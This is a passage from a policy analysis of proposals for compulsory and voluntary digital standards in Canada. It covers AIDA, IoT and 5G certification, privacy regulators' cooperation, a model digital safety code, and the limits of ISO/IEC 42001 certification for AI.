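At the same hearing, Girard said there was "no way" Canada would have regulations governing AI before 2028, whereas compulsory standards could be ready within a year. AIDA, then still before Parliament, left a great deal to later regulations. Hadfield, Arai and Gazendam, in *AI regulation in Canada is moving forward*, had defended that choice as the only way to keep up with the technology, provided the government set and met ambitious deadlines. Sookman (2024), a critic of the bill, thought it undermined parliamentary sovereignty. The federal innovation department would have written and enforced the rules, with shutdown orders and fines that nobody could appeal. Girard's plan would divide that power by having committees draft the rules, but it would also move the drafting further from Parliament.

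AIDA died before it led to any regulations, when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. The forecast has therefore held up so far for general federal rules, but it is too sweeping if it covers every rule on AI in Canada. Osler's *Finding the balance* notes that Quebec's privacy law already requires transparency about fully automated decisions and gives people a right to human review, and that Ontario has legislated on AI in hiring.

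The way AIDA failed does little to support Girard's argument. He blamed the slow process of making regulations, but the bill died before that process could begin, so a separate track for standards would have had no AI law to support.

Europe offers the best test of his other prediction, and the results have been poor. The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC almost two years, until April 2025, to deliver the AI standards, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. A main reason was that the standards weren't ready.

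A year looks optimistic for developing a full set of compulsory AI standards, because companies and civil society groups have more reason to fight over the wording when a standard carries legal weight. Canadian bodies publish digital standards quickly, though, and a single standard on a narrow subject may well take only a year.

The proposal found some support in Ottawa. Girard briefed parliamentarians in September 2023 at the invitation of two senators. In *Canada Needs a New Approach to Digital Rule Making*, Woo and Deacon (2023) backed his call to amend the Act. Deacon complained that Canada regulates "in decades" while technology evolves in months. Girard also met a couple of times with Anita Anand, then the minister responsible for federal regulatory policy. By his account, she was interested in standards and liked incorporation by reference, which the government could already use.

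Neither Parliament nor the government has adopted the separate track. Even a more modest bill to tidy up old regulatory provisions, *An Act respecting regulatory modernization*, was still in committee when the session ended, according to openparliament.ca. As of June 17, 2026, Parliament had not amended the Statutory Instruments Act since the 2015 change on incorporation by reference.

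## Checking that organizations and AI systems comply

Even a compulsory standard changes little if nobody checks whether companies follow it. A buyer usually can't tell how well a manufacturer has secured a camera, or whether an AI hiring tool treats applicants fairly, so companies that neglect security or fairness can charge less than those that don't. Girard therefore pairs most of the standards he proposes with a program for checking compliance.

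A self-declaration is the cheapest check, but the company chooses the evidence. A customer's audit can be stricter, but customers concentrate on their own risks, as a hospital would when buying a diagnostic tool, and other buyers may never see the results. Independent certification produces a mark that every buyer can recognize, and Girard prefers it for physical products. The main weakness of certification is that the manufacturer hires and pays the certifier.

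### Connected devices and 5G

*Standards for Cybersecure IoT Devices* (Girard, 2020) examined devices that connect to the internet, from door sensors to pacemakers. Many had too little memory and processing power for their owners to install security updates, and no global standard covered them. Girard called standards and certification "the last line of defence" where broad regulations were missing.

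NIST, the American standards institute, had drafted guidance listing six capabilities a secure device should have, such as letting only authorized people change its settings or update its software. But NIST set no requirements that a laboratory could test, and instead told manufacturers to work out the details with each customer. Girard wanted a standards body to turn the list into a standard with a certification program. Governments and militaries would then buy only devices that met the standard, which would create a market for secure devices without new regulation.

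Government purchasing only influences companies that want to sell to governments. Girard also wrote that the risks were too high to exempt any device, but a purchasing rule can't cover a cheap camera sold to households. The Atlantic Council (2022) traced device insecurity mainly to economic incentives and concluded that governments should intervene, while warning that a patchwork of rules would add cost. Some governments had already intervened, and the Council's *Security in the billions* covers Britain's mandatory minimum standards, Singapore's product labels and American government purchasing.

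Girard thought that a project by Microsoft and the Taiwanese manufacturer MediaTek had "largely debunked" an objection manufacturers might raise, that better security would make devices too expensive, because it produced a highly secure microcontroller as a proof of concept. The prototype is good evidence that engineers can secure cheap devices, but weaker evidence of whether manufacturers would do so if their customers don't ask for it.

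In *Standards for a Secure 5G Infrastructure*, Girard (2021) proposed a "5G safety code" for Canada, the United States and Mexico. It would set minimum requirements for security and for the health effects of transmission equipment. He hoped that independent certification would change the debate about 5G towers, which protesters had sabotaged in several countries, sometimes because of conspiracy theories. This seems optimistic, since people who distrust phone companies have little reason to trust a certifier that the industry pays.

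He also warned that an equipment maker could cripple a network by deliberately delaying important upgrades. Certification is a poor defence against this because a laboratory can test whether equipment accepts upgrades, but not whether the manufacturer will supply them in five years.

### An advisory body for privacy commissioners

In his September 2023 paper, Girard applied the same thinking to privacy. Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators advise individual organizations, but they had no joint way of influencing standards, so he proposed that they set up a Regulatory Authority Advisory Body. Through it, the regulators would agree on priorities, ask standards bodies to fill the gaps, and review the resulting standards and compliance programs. Each regulator would then decide separately whether to accept them. Girard says none of this would require new legislation.

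Girard borrowed the idea from safety regulators. Chief electrical inspectors sit on an advisory council with industry and consumers, and hold private sessions to discuss the electrical code, certification and counterfeit products. Plumbing regulators have a similar council and a committee of their own. A province can still amend a code or skip an edition.

These precedents show that regulators can cooperate on standards without giving up their own decisions, but privacy commissioners are in a more delicate position. Chief inspectors generally report to ministers and propose rules to them, while commissioners investigate complaints, including complaints about governments. If a commissioner accepted an audit program and a company that passed the audit then misused personal data, the commissioner would have to investigate a failure of a program they had endorsed. Girard's safeguard is that commissioners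 can take part in a committee without having to adopt its standard, but this doesn't help once they have adopted it.

His other precedent is a privacy code from the 1990s. The CSA set up a committee that included Ontario's privacy commissioner and officials from the Ontario and federal commissioners' offices. In March 1996 it published the Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information, with 10 principles on how organizations should collect, use, disclose and protect personal data. A CSA subsidiary offered three levels of recognition:

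- **Declaration:** the organization stated that it intended to apply the code.
- **Verification:** the subsidiary confirmed that the organization had implemented the code to an acceptable standard.
- **Registration:** the organization received the highest level of recognition.

Parliament later copied the code into a schedule of the federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000. Girard calls this a success story, but the tools for checking compliance were much less successful than the text of the standard. Regulators did not refer to the CSA's workbook or guidance in their own documents, and Girard admits that few privacy compliance programs have succeeded in Canada in almost 30 years.

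He suggests that organizations won't invest in such programs unless regulators take part from the start. But regulators did take part in writing the 1996 code, so this can't be the whole explanation. A certificate may also have had little value once the principles were law, because companies had to obey them with or without one.

Girard also hopes that privacy standards can repeat the good safety record of physical products. Even with better figures, that record would be weak evidence that they can. A manufacturer gains nothing when a water heater explodes, whereas a company can profit from using personal data without people's consent. Explosions are also easier to notice than data breaches. Organizations reported more than 109,000 breaches to European authorities in 2022, but that count omits breaches that nobody discovered or reported, and better audits might raise it. Comparing breaches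 at similar companies with and without certification would be more useful, but Girard cites no such comparison.

### The model code for digital safety

Girard's October 2024 brief goes well beyond privacy. It describes a voluntary code that a coalition of organizations with similar values would write, with government officials taking part. Like a safety code, it would state values and objectives in the body and list hundreds of standards, specifications and compliance programs in the annexes. Each working group would maintain a module on one domain. The first modules would cover digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems on which governments and companies can build services. Later ones could cover online platforms, social media and generative AI.

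Girard uses the National Building Code to show how values become requirements. One of its values is that people should be able to escape a fire, which leads to rules on smoke detectors and hallway width. He doesn't try to do the same for generative AI. That would be much harder, because people don't agree on what counts as unreliable content the way they do on what counts as escaping a fire.

A company that broke the code would lose its certification, and perhaps contracts that required it. This could hurt a software supplier whose customers insist on certification, but a company that never joins has no certification to lose. The Digital Governance Standards Institute points out that ignoring a voluntary standard can still lead to lawsuits or put off buyers, and that members of the Digital Governance Council commit to adopting its standards. These pressures are weak against a foreign social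 media company whose users pay nothing. Girard wants the task force behind the code to target the most harmful technologies, but their makers have the least reason to join.

Girard replies that model codes can have an impact without being part of a regulation. He cites the International Code Council, an American body that publishes voluntary building codes. However, much of those codes' influence comes from states and cities adopting them as law.

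Canada's government has since introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Act to address some of the same harms. According to Parliament's summary of the bill, introduced on June 10, operators of regulated services would have to submit digital safety plans to a new commission, whether or not they had signed up to a code. A model code could still help by setting out what a good plan contains. The law firm Miller Thomson expects the commission to oversee a new privacy law as well, so Girard's advisory body would probably need to include the commission.

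Progress on the code has been slow. The Digital Governance Council began exploring its feasibility in 2024. From January to March 2026, the council and the Canadian Digital Service (2026) held three roundtables on digital credentials, payments and data exchange, subjects close to the first planned modules. But the council did not mention the code in the published highlights of its 2025 annual report, and no module appears to have come out so far.

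### Why AI is harder to certify than a water heater

Girard recognizes that the usual kind of certification won't work for generative AI. A laboratory can test a few water heaters and learn a lot about the others, because they share a design and do the same job in every house. He writes that generative AI, by contrast, constantly learns, adapts and changes, so companies would need ongoing monitoring and verification to keep their validation.

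Girard's conclusion is right, but his reason is only partly right. Developers usually fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before they release it. Every copy is then identical, so in that respect AI models vary less than water heaters do. But the developer may replace the model a few months later, and customers may connect it to new data or tools. People also use it for a huge range of tasks, and a chatbot that passes a thousand test questions may still fail on the next one, especially if someone is trying to make it fail.

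Continuing verification would therefore have to cover at least the following:

1. The certificate names the version of the model and the instructions, data and tools that go with it.
2. An assessor tests that combination for a stated use.
3. The company reports significant changes, and the assessor decides whether to repeat the tests.
4. The company monitors the system in use and reports failures, and the certifier can withdraw the certificate.

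Girard doesn't say how large a change should trigger a new test, or who is responsible when a hospital adds its own data to a model from another company. Developers will have to retest constantly if the threshold is too low, but with too high a threshold, the certificate will soon describe a version of the system that is no longer in use.

A standard can require tests and records, but it can't supply a method of control that engineers don't yet have. A witness told the ethics committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2025) that methods for controlling AI lagged "drastically" behind its capabilities, and that nobody would build a nuclear plant without knowing how to control the reaction.

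### Accountants, engineers and new professions

Girard sees a large role for chartered professionals in checking compliance. Software engineers could oversee the development and testing of new systems, and chartered accountants could monitor and audit them. He also expects new professions, such as "data comptrollers" to manage access and sharing along the data value chain. The model code would refer to these professionals' codes of conduct.

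Girard bases the accountants' role on ISO 17029, a 2019 international standard for bodies that validate and verify claims. He calls its release a "watershed moment" because it formally opened this work to professionals such as accountants and engineers. For example, a company might claim that it deletes job applicants' data after a year. An accountant would agree on criteria with the company, examine its records and give a conclusion that customers could rely on.

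This suits accountants well when the evidence is in records, but less well when the claim is that a hiring tool is unbiased, because checking that requires statistical testing and a decision about what counts as bias. The standard also lets trade associations own verification programs, so an industry could design the checks on its own members.

The accounting profession has moved in the direction Girard expected. BriefGlance's *PwC Canada Launches ISO 42001 Certification to Define AI Trust* (2026) reported in February that PwC Canada had become the first of the four largest accounting firms to offer certification of AI management systems in North America. CanadianSME's *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI* cites the firm's survey finding that 45 percent of Canadian chief executives had formal processes for responsible AI, so the service should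 have many potential clients.

The Digital Governance Council is also expanding its own checks. Biometric Update's *Digital governance continues to firm up in Canada* described the council's new trustmark for data integrity and security, which the civic engagement platform PlaceSpeak was piloting. In 2025 the council said it was verifying digital practices at six times the previous year's rate, but its published highlights gave no totals. Some of the checking has grown faster than the rules for how to do it, since the standard on minimum requirements for verification in the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* was still at a very early stage in May 2026.

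### What an AI certificate shows

The main certificate now available is for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and risk controls for AI. The certificate doesn't establish that a particular model is accurate, fair or safe.

The Standards Council of Canada piloted assessments of both an organization and an AI system before the standard came out. Its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) describes how the accounting firm EY assessed ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution, against a draft of the standard. Separately, the Responsible AI Institute assessed one of ATB's systems, which makes recommendations to customers.

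| | Check on the organization | Check on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | EY | Responsible AI Institute |
| Criteria | Draft of ISO/IEC 42001 | The institute's own scheme, with about 100 questions |
| Main difficulty | Finding out whether ATB's list of its AI models was complete | Deciding which controls applied and what performance was acceptable |

The incomplete list matters because an organization can't manage AI that it doesn't know it has. ATB's staff could be using open-source tools, models from vendors or AI features inside ordinary business software. Vendors don't have to accept the controls in the standard. The participants disagreed about what words such as "bias" meant, and their comments came too late to change the text.

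ATB filled in the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about an AI system's risks, before and after the work, and its score for reducing risks improved. The Standards Council of Canada saw a potential link between certification and better risk management, but this was one company with no comparison group. EY also helped ATB work towards compliance, which a certifier wouldn't normally do, so some of the gain may have come from the advice. A better score also doesn't show that the recommendations improved.

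The pilot also revealed a practical obstacle to Girard's plans for accountants, whose professional conduct rules may interfere with assessments under ISO standards. The SCC wanted the professional bodies and standards organizations to resolve the conflicts.

By September 2025 the SCC had accredited its first certifier for the standard, MHM Advisory. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for the SCC, Sartoretto (2025) describes the standard as deliberately general. For riskier uses, she recommends pairing it with sector-specific schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as the food industry does. MHM's clients ask how they can know that models "are trained responsibly". A management certificate only partly answers this question, by showing that an accredited body has audited the supplier's procedures.

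Certifiers sometimes promise more than an audit of procedures can show. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* describes certification as demonstrating that a client's AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". Such an audit can support the claim about management, but a well-run company can still release a biased model.

Canada now plans to certify products as well. According to Law360 Canada's *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*, the federal government promised in its June 2026 AI strategy to create a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" to help people identify trustworthy AI products, and to renew funding for the SCC's work on AI. This certification is closer to the mark on a water heater, so it will face the problems of changing models and open-ended use.

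Checking compliance will also require people who can test the models. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI for All Needs Assurance for All* warns that institutions without this ability would have to rely on foreign vendors' claims that their models are safe. The article proposes a shared public service for assessing AI, much as the National Research Council maintains measurement standards for every Canadian laboratory. Girard expects professionals and certification bodies to do most of this work, but small firms and hospitals may not be able to afford them. A public service could do the difficult testing once for everyone.
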